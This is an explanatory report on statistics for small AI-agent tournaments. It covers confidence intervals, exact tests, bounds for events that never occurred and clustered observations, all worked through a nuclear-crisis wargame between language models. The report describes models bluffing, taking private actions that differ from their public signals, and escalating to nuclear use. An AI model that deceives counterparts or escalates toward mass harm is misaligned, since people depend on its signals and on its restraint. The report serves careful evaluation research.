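# Statistical inference for small head-to-head tournaments between AI agents

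## What is a small tournament between AI agents meant to show?

In a head-to-head tournament between AI agents, AI systems play games against one another while a researcher records who wins and how each side behaves. The games range from chess and poker to negotiations and simulated wars. Some researchers want to rank the agents, while others want to know whether a system bluffs or how readily it escalates a conflict, because those traits matter for safety. Many of these tournaments are small, with a few agents and a few dozen games. Researchers use statistical inference to estimate from those games how the agents would play in further ones, but estimates based on a few dozen games can be far off.

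In this report, an *agent* is a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) together with the prompt, tools and software through which it acts. Engineers call the surrounding software a harness, and changing it can change how the agent plays. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes Game Arena, a standing competition run by Google DeepMind and the data-science platform Kaggle, where a model with a new harness enters as a new contestant. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) also keeps a separate record for each combination of model and harness, with twelve appearances per combination in each of ten Eurogames. A *game* is one complete contest, a *series* is all the games between the same two agents, and a *condition* is a setting that the experimenter varies, such as whether a game has a deadline.

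People use tournaments to make claims about an agent's strength or its disposition. *Strength* is the agent's chance of winning against stated opponents under stated conditions. *Disposition* is how readily the agent does something, such as escalate or deceive, whether or not it wins. An agent can lose every game and still bluff in most of them, so a league table doesn't measure disposition.

It is also easy to mistake an effect of the game's setup for a disposition of the model. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. In the first two versions of the game, the players found ways out of the crisis. In the third, one side was given an explicit objective to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear weapons were launched. League and Dawson suspect that the objective, rather than a fixed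 disposition of the model, caused the escalation, but they note that a few runs of each version are not enough to tell.

### Why the tournaments stay small

The most obvious reason to keep a tournament small is money. Plomecka and colleagues spent $1.438 million on 147,015 contests between 39 models in ten kinds of game. Giving every pair its full quota of games would have cost $3.807 million. One poker contest lasts 100 hands, requires about 258 model calls per side, and costs $35.51. Coding contests are no cheaper. In *SWE-Duel* (2026), an arena for coding agents, one newcomer's matches against all ten incumbents would have cost about $379.

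The number of pairings makes this worse. With *n* agents there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible series, so three agents make 3 series, ten make 45, and 39 make 741. Adding one game to each series adds that many games to the schedule. Game Arena saved money by giving fewer games to pairs whose order already looked clear, and as a result the average pair of models met only about 12 times at chess. Even a very large tournament can therefore include few games between any one pair. Game Arena's organisers acknowledge that their quotas were operational settings and were not based on calculating how many games the question required.

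The length of wargames adds another difficulty, since a single crisis can run for dozens of turns, with pages of reasoning at each. League and Dawson say that small run sizes with uncontrolled variables are the norm in wargaming. They attribute this to real limits on resources and say that other sciences would not accept it.

### The games that nobody played

If the same two agents play the same game twice, the result can change. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, and many games add dice rolls or other chance events. A record of five wins and one loss is therefore a sample of six games from the very large population of games the same agents could have played. The researcher wants to use the sample to learn about that population.

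But which population? The *target quantity* (statisticians say *estimand*) is the exact number that a tournament is meant to estimate, with its population of games, opponents and conditions. "Claude is stronger than GPT" does not name one. "The probability that this version of Claude, with this prompt, beats this version of GPT in a border crisis with a 15-turn limit, taking each side half the time" does. Where a claim covers several scenarios, the target also needs weights. Write *p*ₛ for the agent's chance of winning in scenario *s* and *w*ₛ for the share of the population that scenario makes up, with the shares adding to one. The target is then

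θ = Σ *w*ₛ *p*ₛ.

If a researcher doesn't state how to weight the scenarios, their weights depend on the schedule, and the scenario that happened to get the most games counts the most.

*Age of LLM* (2026), a one-on-one strategy benchmark, shows how much pooling matches played under different rules can change a result. Its 54 matches span seven versions of the rules. All 18 matches under the earlier versions ended in nuclear victory, compared with 28 of the 36 under the later ones. The nuclear share is therefore 85% across all matches but 78% under the later rules alone. The paper rightly leads with 78%, because the 85% describes a mix of rule sets that no future match will use.

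The second choice is whether the result should describe only the scenarios in the experiment or the wider class they represent. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes this distinction for question-and-answer tests in *New Report*, its announcement of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). *New Report* separates benchmark accuracy, meaning performance on one fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, meaning performance across the larger universe of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain because the test contains only a selection of those questions. Two models can differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

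In a tournament, replaying seven crisis scenarios a thousand times each would show almost exactly how two agents perform in those seven, but would leave uncertain how they would perform in an eighth.

*Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) uses the term *target substitution* for the usual mistake, which is to answer a question that is easier to compute in place of a hard one. In a tournament, the hard question is usually how the agents would behave in other settings, and the easier substitute is which agent won more of these games.

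The sampling picture is limited because, as *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) points out, there is no well-defined population of all possible prompts to draw from at random, and a trivial change of wording may turn an experiment into a different one. The same is true of crisis scenarios, which somebody has to invent. No formula covers generalizing from the scenarios in the experiment to scenarios in general, so doing so will always rest partly on judgment about how typical the invented ones are.

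### Intervals, p-values and power

Once the target is fixed, four terms describe how well the data pin it down.

A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate, built by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments. Suppose a hundred laboratories each ran their own copy of a tournament and computed a 95% interval for an agent's win rate. If the method works as intended, about 95 of those intervals would contain the true rate. The actual share is the method's *coverage*, and with very few games, some popular methods have coverage below the stated level. The 95% describes the method over many repetitions, because any single interval either contains the true value or doesn't.

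A *p-value* is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those seen if there is no true difference. If two evenly matched agents play six independent games with no draws, each of the 64 possible sequences of results is equally likely. Two of these are sweeps, one for each agent, so a 6–0 result has a p-value of 2/64, or about 3%. Fourteen of the sequences are 5–1 or more lopsided, in either direction, so a 5–1 result has a p-value of 14/64, or about 22%.

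The *significance level* is the threshold that a researcher sets in advance, commonly 5%. If the p-value is at or below it, the researcher declares the difference statistically significant. The threshold limits how often the researcher will declare a difference between agents that are equal. At 5%, the result of a six-game series is significant only if one agent wins every game.

*Power* is the probability that a study detects a true difference of a given size. Suppose one agent's true win rate is 75%, which is a large advantage. It would win all six games of a series with probability 0.75⁶, or about 18%, so a six-game series would fail to detect the advantage about 82% of the time.

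Confusing these terms leads to two common misreadings. One is to read a p-value of 3% as a 3% chance that the agents are equal, when the calculation assumes that they are equal. The other is to read a non-significant result as strong evidence that the agents are equal, when it is only weak evidence if the study had little power to detect a difference.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran a tournament of such six-game series for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and a preview release of Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, for a total of 18, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, bringing the total to 21.

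The two fictional states are loosely based on the early Cold War. State Alpha has the larger and more accurate nuclear arsenal, with 1,944 warheads to State Beta's 347, while State Beta has the larger conventional army. State Alpha was the aggressor in every game, and each model played each side in several games.

On each turn, both agents follow the same steps without seeing the other's current move. They assess the situation and their opponent, forecast the opponent's next action, and then choose a public signal of their intent and a private action, which need not match the signal. The actions come from a ladder of 30 options that runs from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to an all-out nuclear strike. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

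Territory shifts towards the side that escalates further, and a lead of five points ends the game in a knockout. By design, a nuclear-level action also carries a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that pushes it one to three rungs higher, and 18 of the 21 games had at least one such accident. Any of these games could have ended differently if replayed with identical agents.

Payne used seven scenarios. Three were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns: a test of alliance leadership and two versions of a rising power challenging a declining one. Four had deadlines of between 12 and 20 turns: a race for minerals, a fear of imminent first strike, a threat to the regime's survival, and a military standoff. In the games with deadlines, whoever held more territory at the deadline won, unless a knockout came first. The tournament lasted 329 turns and produced about 780,000 words of model reasoning, or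 about 37,000 words a game.

These are the results of the 18 games between different models. The first agent named in each row has its wins first.

| | Open-ended | Deadline | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude against Gemini | 3–0 | 2–1 | 5–1 |
| Claude against GPT-5.2 | 3–0 | 0–3 | 3–3 |
| Gemini against GPT-5.2 | 1–0 | 2–3 | 3–3 |
| Claude, all rivals | 6–0 | 2–4 | 8–4 |
| GPT-5.2, all rivals | 0–4 | 6–2 | 6–6 |
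| Gemini, all rivals | 1–3 | 3–5 | 4–8 |

The first of Payne's two main conclusions is that the models have distinct strategic "personalities". Payne calls Claude a "calculating hawk" that builds trust at low stakes and then exceeds its own signals once the crisis turns nuclear. GPT-5.2 is "Jekyll and Hyde", and Gemini is "the madman", unpredictable throughout. The evidence for this claim about disposition goes beyond wins and losses. Actions came close to the declared signal 72% of the time for Claude and 75% for GPT-5.2, but only 50% for Gemini. In *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for general readers, Payne describes three very different approaches and says they are consistent with his earlier game theory experiments.

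The second conclusion is that deadlines greatly change the models' behaviour. GPT-5.2 won none of its open-ended games and 75% of its deadline games, while Claude's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. GPT-5.2's typical peak on the escalation ladder rose from 175, where a state moves tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900, which is beyond an explicit threat to destroy cities. Payne infers that a model that looks restrained under one time framing may be dangerous under another, and that safety tests should vary the framing. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) presented this "deadline effect" as one of the findings most relevant to policy.

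Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also differ from the open-ended ones in their stories and stakes, because each deadline was built into its scenario. Whether time pressure itself made the difference needs separate analysis. Payne also says that 21 games are enough to identify major patterns but not to give robust statistical confidence in every finding. League and Dawson, whose players had freeform moves and at first no set goals, offer a rival reading in which the game's design causes the escalation that Payne attributes partly to the models.

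Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported Claude as the most successful model, with a 67% win rate. That figure is 8 wins in 12 games, which is a small sample for estimating a win rate. It is also an average over the mix of conditions that Payne scheduled, and nobody stated how much weight each condition received.

Weighting open-ended games and games with deadlines equally leaves Claude's win rate unchanged, because it played six of each. GPT-5.2 won none of its four open-ended games and 75% of its eight games with deadlines, so equal weighting lowers its win rate from 50% to 37.5%. Gemini's falls only from 33% to 31%. GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini therefore shrinks from 17 points to about 6, although the result of every game is the same. The right weighting depends on which population of crises the win rate is meant to describe.

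The three self-play games give some evidence of how a model tends to behave, but not of how strong it is, because the same model plays both sides. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by turn 4 and a knockout by turn 7. However, each pair played only one game, and the scenarios were different.

Some of the paper's secondary counts disagree. The text gives the knockout rate as 86% of games, or 18 of 21, but a table of game lengths lists knockouts in 8 of 9 open-ended games and 11 of 12 games with deadlines, for a total of 19. Those 21 games include self-play; without it, there are 7 open-ended games and 11 with deadlines. One passage counts twelve comeback victories and gives their share as 35% of games, which would fit a tournament of 34. The footnotes also place the only open-ended game between Gemini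 and GPT-5.2 in the minerals scenario, which the appendix lists only with a 15-turn deadline. The head-to-head table is internally consistent, with six games per series and rows that add up to 18 wins and 18 losses. That table and the game records Payne posted online are the safest basis for calculation.

All three models are now out of date, as Payne expected. In the Game Arena ranking that Plomecka and colleagues published in November 2026, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.2 are 23rd and 24th of 39. Claude Sonnet 4 is not listed, and its successor, Sonnet 4.5, is 35th, below the two models that Sonnet 4 outscored in Payne's crises. The different games and the different version of Claude could both account for that reversal. These 18 results are not a sound basis for choosing a model today, but they are still useful data because the published record is complete and small enough to check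 by hand.

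## How much do a few games say about a win rate?

Claude won 8 of its 12 games against other models, an observed win rate of 67%. Its true win rate, meaning the share it would win over endless repeats of the same schedule, could be well above or below that. Several methods can be used to calculate a confidence interval for the true rate. They agree closely when there are thousands of games but differ when there are only twelve, and the most familiar method is unreliable with six.

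All of them start from the same model of a win count. Each game is an independent trial in which the agent has the same chance *p* of winning. The number of wins in *n* games then follows the binomial distribution:

P(*k* wins) = C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of orders in which *k* wins can fall among *n* games. Games that share a scenario can break the assumption of independence, in which case the true uncertainty may be larger than these formulas give.

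### Four intervals for eight wins in twelve

Write *p̂* = *k*/*n* for the observed win rate and *z* for 1.96, the number of standard deviations on either side of the mean that enclose 95% of a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The textbook interval, known as the Wald interval, is

*p̂* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*).

The square root is the standard error, which measures how far the observed rate typically falls from the true one. For Claude it is 0.136, so the interval is 67% plus or minus 27 points, or 40% to 93%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent observations is approximately normal, but there are only twelve games here.

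The Wald formula also calculates the standard error from the observed rate, as if that were the true one. Suppose Claude's true win rate were 90%. The standard error would then be 0.087, and the observed 67% would lie 2.7 standard errors below the truth, which is very unlikely. Yet 90% is inside the Wald interval. Edwin Wilson's method of 1927 gives each candidate value of *p* its own standard error and keeps the candidates that satisfy

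|*p̂* − *p*| ≤ *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

Squaring both sides and solving the quadratic for *p* gives the limits of the Wilson interval:

[*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

For Claude, the interval runs from 39% to 86%. Its centre is 63% rather than 67% because the formula pulls the estimate towards 50%. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) describes a shortcut by Agresti and Coull that gives nearly the same result by adding two wins and two losses to the record and then using the Wald formula. Claude's record becomes 10 wins in 16, and the shortcut also gives 39% to 86%.

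The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the normal approximation and works from the binomial probabilities themselves. Its lower limit *p*_L and upper limit *p*_U solve

P(*k* or more wins, if *p* = *p*_L) = 2.5% and P(*k* or fewer wins, if *p* = *p*_U) = 2.5%.

An agent with a true win rate of 35% would win eight or more games out of twelve about 2.5% of the time, and an agent with a true win rate of 90% would win eight or fewer about 2.5% of the time. Claude's 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for eight wins in twelve games is therefore 35% to 90%.

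The fourth method is Bayesian. It starts from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible win rates before any games, and updates it with the results to get a *posterior*. If the prior is uniform, so that every win rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the posterior after *k* wins in *n* games is the distribution Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k* + 1). Cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves a 95% *credible interval*. For Claude, the posterior is Beta(9, 5) and the interval is 39% to 86%.

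Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is inside a 95% credible interval. People often wrongly say the same about confidence intervals. The posterior also gives other probabilities directly, such as an 87% probability that Claude's win rate over this schedule is above 50%.

Here are the four intervals for Claude's full record and for three possible results of a six-game series.

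| Record | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Beta posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–4 | 40–93% | 39–86% | 35–90% | 39–86% |
| 6–0 | 100–100% | 61–100% | 54–100% | 59–100% |
| 5–1 | 54–113% | 44–97% | 36–100% | 42–96% |
| 3–3 | 10–90% | 19–81% | 12–88% | 18–82% |

All four intervals for the 8–4 record include 50%, so the twelve games are compatible with Claude being no better than these opponents, and also with it beating them 85% of the time.

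### Why the textbook interval fails

After a 6–0 sweep, *p̂* is 1, so *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) is 0 and the Wald interval has zero width. Taken literally, this would mean that six games are enough to prove the agent never loses. After 5–1, the interval extends above 100%. In a six-game series, 3–3 is the only result for which the Wald interval has nonzero width and stays between 0% and 100%.

The 5–1 interval also rules out an even match, because its lower limit is 54%, yet evenly matched agents produce a result at least that lopsided 22% of the time.

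These failures occur in real evaluations. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) calculated intervals for language models on a tool-use test with 20 questions and a mathematics contest with 15. Some of the Wald intervals had zero width, and others extended beyond the possible range.

The Wald interval has odd-looking limits and, more seriously, contains the true win rate less often than it should. An agent with a true win rate of 90% wins all six games of a six-game series 53% of the time. Each time, the Wald interval shrinks to the single point 100% and misses the true value. Overall, the nominal 95% Wald interval has 47% coverage, while the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals both have 98%.

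The Wald interval's coverage can also change suddenly with a small change in the sample size or the true proportion, as *Confidence Intervals Based on the Modified Chi-Squared Distribution* (2025) describes. This happens because six games have only seven possible scores, and so only seven possible intervals. The interval for a 2–4 result ends just above 71.0%, so when the true win rate rises from 71.0% to 71.1%, that interval stops containing it and coverage falls by about five percentage points.

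Bowyer and colleagues measured the problem by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates from a uniform distribution. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 independent results). They built intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5% and counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. They tested the four methods above and the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed results to estimate how much the average varies.

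The Wald and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their stated coverage. Even with 100 results, the 95% Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. Both were also wider than necessary for the coverage they achieved. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their stated coverage at every sample size, including three results.

The coverage of the 95% Wald interval falls much further below 95% in a series of typical length. Averaged over win rates in the same way, its exact coverage is 50% for three games and 68% for six. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) gives 85.1% for a sample of 20, compared with 95.3% for the Wilson interval.

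The main simulation favours the Bayesian method because the method's uniform prior is the distribution that generated the true rates, and a Bayesian interval with the right prior automatically has correct average coverage. Bowyer and colleagues therefore reran the simulation with true rates that clustered around the middle, near the top or near the bottom, and with rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%. With little data, the mismatched prior made the Bayesian intervals too wide, which is safer than making them too narrow, and the problem faded quickly as the data grew. The Bayesian coverage generally did not fall below that of the Wald interval.

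They recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for a single success rate. Both are easy to compute with standard software, and neither does worse than Wald on large samples, so there is no need to decide how many results are enough for the central limit theorem. The Bayesian approach also extends to more complicated data for which no convenient formula exists. The older literature mostly agrees about Wilson. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) cites a well-known review that recommends Wilson, or a Bayesian interval with a slightly different prior, for small samples. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025), which covers sample sizes up to 1,000, recommends an adjusted form of Wilson instead, especially for small samples and proportions near 0 or 1.

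### When the exact interval is worth its width

Bowyer and colleagues regard Clopper-Pearson as too conservative, and on average it is. Its coverage is usually above 95%, which makes its intervals wide. For Claude's 8–4 record, the interval spans 55 percentage points, compared with 47 for Wilson. The Bayesian interval takes both limits from quantiles of Beta(9, 5), while Clopper-Pearson takes its lower limit from Beta(8, 5) and its upper limit from Beta(9, 4). Clopper-Pearson is wider because it in effect leaves out a win when it calculates the lower limit and a loss when it calculates the upper one.

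The wider Clopper-Pearson interval guarantees at least 95% coverage for every true win rate and every number of games, whereas Wilson coverage is close to 95% only on average. If an agent with a true win rate of 98% plays six games, the Wilson interval contains 98% only if the agent wins them all, which happens 89% of the time. The Clopper-Pearson interval contains it 99% of the time.

After a 4–0 result, the Wilson interval runs from 51% to 100%, which excludes an even match, while the Clopper-Pearson interval starts at 40% and includes one. Two evenly matched agents will produce a 4–0 sweep, one way or the other, in one four-game series out of eight. Anyone who treats the Wilson interval as proof that one agent is better will therefore be wrong about equal agents 12.5% of the time instead of 5%.

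Clopper-Pearson is also safer when only one limit matters, as when a safety evaluation needs an upper bound on how often an agent does something dangerous. Wilson's errors at the two ends of the interval can offset each other. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) notes that researchers usually plot coverage for both tails together, which makes Wilson look better than plotting one tail would.

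It is reasonable to describe a win rate with a Wilson or uniform-prior Beta interval, and to use Clopper-Pearson when a claim depends on the interval's upper or lower limit.

### Bringing in outside evidence

A Bayesian analysis can use a non-uniform prior. If earlier tournaments suggest that these agents are closely matched, a prior concentrated around 50% can include that knowledge and narrow the interval. This is appealing when each game is expensive to run, and it can be justified. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, in *Don't Pass@k*, list the option of using prior evidence where appropriate as an advantage of their Bayesian method for evaluating language models.

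A modest-looking prior can outweigh the results of a small tournament. Beta(10, 10), a bell-shaped prior centred on 50%, adds the equivalent of nine wins and nine losses to the uniform prior. Combined with Claude's 8–4 record, it gives an estimated win rate of 56% and an interval of 39% to 73%. That interval is 14 points narrower than the one from the uniform prior, but most of the games behind it are imaginary. A researcher who expected Claude to dominate might choose Beta(100, 20) instead and get an estimate of 82% from the same 12 games.

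The case for a strong prior therefore depends on how relevant the earlier evidence is. Payne sees striking parallels between the models' behaviour in his crises and in an earlier study of nearly 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. But those decisions come from a different game and an earlier generation of models, and no formula converts them into an equivalent number of nuclear crises. Bowyer and colleagues used uniform priors throughout for a similar reason. An informative prior gives the best intervals only if it matches the true distribution of rates, which researchers seldom know. Researchers who use one can show its influence by also reporting the result under a uniform prior.

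### An exact test for one series

Often the question about a series is simply whether the winner is really stronger. The exact *sign test* answers it by extending the earlier count of six-game sequences to a series of any length. When the winner has taken *k* of *n* games and there were no draws, the two-sided p-value is

p-value = 2 × [C(*n*, *k*) + C(*n*, *k* + 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2ⁿ.

The factor of 2 is included because a lopsided result in favor of either agent would have counted as evidence of a difference. A researcher who committed in advance to testing only one direction, such as "the newer model is stronger", could leave it out.

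For a sweep, the formula reduces to 2/2ⁿ. A 3–0 result has a p-value of 0.25, a 4–0 result 0.125 and a 5–0 result 0.0625. At 6–0 the p-value is 0.03, so a sweep needs at least six games to pass the 5% threshold. An agent that loses once needs to finish 8–1 to pass, and one that loses twice needs 10–2, provided the researcher fixed the length of the series beforehand.

In Payne's tournament, Claude's 5–1 series against Gemini has a p-value of 0.22, and the two 3–3 series contain no evidence of a difference. Claude's overall record of 8–4 has a p-value of 0.39. Splitting the games into those with and without deadlines leaves at most five games for any pair of models under either condition, so none of the six resulting records could have been significant, whatever the outcomes. Claude beat GPT-5.2 3–0 without a deadline and lost 0–3 with one, and each result has a p-value of 0.25. Whether the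 change between them is significant requires a separate test that uses both results.

The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval excludes a 50% win rate if and only if the sign test's two-sided p-value is 5% or lower. The interval is more useful to report because it also shows how large the advantage might be. After a 6–0 sweep, the true win rate could be anywhere from 54% to nearly 100%, so the winner might be only slightly stronger than its opponent or able to beat it almost every time.

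#### Draws

Payne's tournament had no draws because even a tiny lead in territory decided a game that reached its time limit. GPT-5.2's game against itself ended with a balance of only −0.48 and would have been a draw under other rules.

The way draws are counted can change the result. Suppose one agent wins 5 games, draws 15 and loses none. The sign test drops the draws and treats the result as 5–0, with a p-value of 0.0625. Its win rate among decisive games is 100%, which hides how many games were draws. Chess scoring counts a draw as half a point, so the agent scores 12.5 out of 20, or 62.5%.

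That second figure is a reasonable summary, but putting it into the binomial formulas is a mistake. Those formulas assume that every game scores 0 or 1, whereas these games scored ½ or 1, so the scores varied much less. The binomial standard error would be 0.108, more than twice the 0.048 calculated from the actual scores. Even the smaller standard error should be treated with caution, because the sample had no losses.

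Hariri and colleagues handle draws more cleanly by modeling all the outcomes at once with a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. The researcher can then give wins, draws and losses any weights. In the example, a uniform prior gives estimated chances of 26% for a win, 70% for a draw and 4% for a loss, and an expected score of 61%. The estimated loss rate is above zero even though no losses occurred. Whichever method researchers use, they should decide how to treat draws before seeing the results, because that choice determines which quantity the tournament estimates.

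### Events that never happened

Safety researchers care especially about rare, extreme behaviour, and a small tournament will often contain no examples of it. Claude never reached all-out strategic nuclear war in its 14 appearances, counting its game against itself as two. Payne describes this as a bright red line that Claude would not cross. How strongly do 14 appearances support that claim?

If an agent does something in a share *p* of its games, the chance that it never does it in *n* independent games is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

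(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This one-sided 95% upper bound is 19% for 14 appearances. An agent that started a strategic nuclear war in 19% of crises would still have about a 5% chance of getting through all 14 without one.

The *rule of three* approximates the upper bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), as roughly 3/*n*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so 0.05^(1/*n*) is about e^(−3/*n*), which is about 1 − 3/*n* for large *n*. For 100 clean games the rule gives 3%, and the exact bound is 2.95%. For 14 it gives 21%, which is slightly too high.

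Even the 19% bound is a little generous to Claude, because the two copies in the self-play game faced each other in the same crisis and are hardly separate tests. The bound is 21% if we count 13 games, and 22% if we count only the 12 games against other models.

The bound also depends on how the event is defined. GPT-5.2 reached strategic nuclear war in 2 of its 14 appearances and Gemini in 1, but only Gemini chose it deliberately. Both times, GPT-5.2 had chosen a lesser action that the game's accident rule raised to the maximum. If only deliberate choices count, GPT-5.2 has none, like Claude, and the same bound of 19%.

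If we compare what they reached, the contrast between none for Claude and two for GPT-5.2 is still weak. If chance alone distributed two such events over these two models' 28 appearances, both would occur for the same model 48% of the time. That is the p-value from *Fisher's exact test*, the standard way to compare two small proportions without a normal approximation.

Payne has other evidence for the red line. Claude repeatedly escalated as far as threatening strategic strikes, and it explained in its written reasoning that the threat showed resolve without using the weapons. This evidence makes a real reluctance more plausible than the count alone would. It does not lower the bound, because an agent can explain its restraint in 14 crises and abandon it in the next.

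The same calculation applies to Payne's finding that no model chose any of the eight concessions on the escalation ladder. For 21 games the upper bound is 13%, so a concession by either side could still occur in about one game out of eight. The calculation also applies to perfect records, such as GPT-5.2's four losses in four open-ended games, where the upper bound on its true win rate is 53%.

### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

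Two win rates estimated from separate sets of games can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap, although readers of bar charts tend to take overlapping error bars to mean there is no real difference. If the estimates have standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂, the standard error of their difference is √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is smaller than *s*₁ + *s*₂ because independent errors partly cancel. The difference is significant at the 5% level when it exceeds 1.96√(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), but two 95% Wald intervals overlap until it exceeds 1.96(*s*₁ + *s*₂). If both standard errors equal *s*, these thresholds are 2.77*s* and 3.92*s*.

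When two 95% intervals just touch, the p-value for the difference is about 0.006, as Arawjo (2026) notes in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*. Suppose one agent wins 60 of 100 games against a fixed opponent and another wins 45 of 100. Their Wilson intervals, 50% to 69% and 36% to 55%, overlap, yet the p-value for the difference is about 0.03.

Many AI developers draw shorter bars, one standard error on either side, which lead to the opposite mistake. Arawjo points out that these bars give only about 68% confidence, although viewers treat them as near certainty. When two of them just touch, the p-value is about 0.16, so a visible gap may be weak evidence of a real difference. If a chart doesn't label its error bars, readers can't tell which mistake to guard against.

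A single head-to-head series is an exception. One agent's wins are the other's losses, so the errors in their win rates are equal and opposite, and do not cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. If the winner's interval is 44% to 97%, the loser's is 3% to 56%. The two intervals overlap exactly when the winner's includes 50%, so checking for overlap is the same as testing against an even match. The exception applies only partly to Claude's 8–4 record and Gemini's 4–8, because half of each model's games were against the other and half were against GPT-5.2.

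The better approach is to calculate an interval for the difference itself. For two independent records, Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing a few thousand win rates from each agent's Beta posterior, subtracting them in pairs, and taking the middle 95% of the differences. In their simulations, this interval had good coverage at all sample sizes, while the Wald interval covered the true difference far too rarely in small samples.

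### Intervals in recent agent papers

Some recent papers on game-playing agents already report small samples well. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on six arcade-style games, with five runs on each of five levels. It gives a 95% Wilson interval for each win rate, calculated from 25 runs, and rejects the Wald interval because it is unreliable near 0% and 100%. None of the models ever won at Boulderdash, so Wald would have given each of them an interval of 0% to 0%, while Wilson gives 0% to 13%.

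Li and colleagues' comparisons between models are less secure. They ran 697 pairwise tests on individual levels and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. With five runs per model, the uncorrected p-value can't go below 0.008, even when one model wins every run and the other wins none. They then argue that the gaps are real because the Wilson intervals of the best and worst models don't overlap. They are probably right, because non-overlap is a strict standard and Gemini 3 Flash won 20 of 25 runs of Aliens, compared with 2 for GPT-4o-mini. But each interval pools five levels, so it uses five times as much data as each test, and it treats runs on the same level as independent.

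In *RTSGAMEBENCH*, Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2026) had agents play a real-time strategy game, mostly against its built-in AI, with 30 runs in each setting. They publish 90% Wilson intervals and warn that an agent with no wins in 30 runs could still have a true win rate of about 8%. This warning is useful because their tables contain many zeros. The exact bound is slightly higher, at 9.5%, because Wilson's upper limit is a little too low when the count is zero.

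Intervals for the human players would have been useful because their width shows how uncertain the win rates are. The paper omits them on the grounds that ten runs make them too wide to be informative. People won 7 of 10 games in the hardest free-for-all setting, which gives a 90% Wilson interval of 44% to 87%. No agent won any of its 30 games there, so reporting the interval would have shown readers that the human lead holds despite the uncertainty.

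One of Kim and colleagues' claims does depend on the choice of method. Their agent won 14 of 20 duels against the strongest rival, and they note that the 90% Wilson interval, 52% to 84%, lies above 50%. But the 95% Wilson interval starts at 48%, and the exact sign test gives a p-value of 0.12. The agent may well be the stronger of the two, and its better results against the built-in AI also suggest this, but the result of these 20 duels is not enough to establish it.

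## Which observations count as independent?

The formulas for win rates assume that observations are independent, and turns from the same game aren't. Payne's 21 games lasted 329 turns, and both agents moved on every turn, so each model made about 220 decisions in only 14 appearances. If a researcher estimated how often a model keeps its word by counting decisions instead of appearances, those formulas would give a far narrower interval, but it would be wrong.

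Territory won on one turn carries over to the next, and the agents remember earlier turns. In Payne's simulation, an agent's memory of its opponent's moves fades over time, but a move that went far beyond what the opponent had signalled stays prominent no matter how old it is. Even an accident can leave such a memory, because only the side whose move went wrong knows it was an accident. A game that turns hostile early is therefore likely to stay hostile, and its later turns partly repeat the evidence from earlier ones.

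A *cluster* is a group of observations that resemble each other because they share a game, a scenario or a *seed* (the number that fixes a game's random events). The two agents in a game also influence each other, which requires separate methods.

### The design effect

The *intra-cluster correlation*, *r*, is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. If *r* is 0, one turn of a game gives no information about the others. If *r* is 1, every turn of a game gives the same result, and the first turn is as informative as the whole game. Write σ_b² for the variance between clusters and σ_w² for the variance within them. Then

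*r* = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

Suppose there are *k* games of *m* turns each. Averaging over all the turns divides the variance within games by *km*, but it divides the variance between games only by *k*. With σ² for the total variance, the variance of the average is

σ_b²/*k* + σ_w²/*km* = (σ²/*km*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

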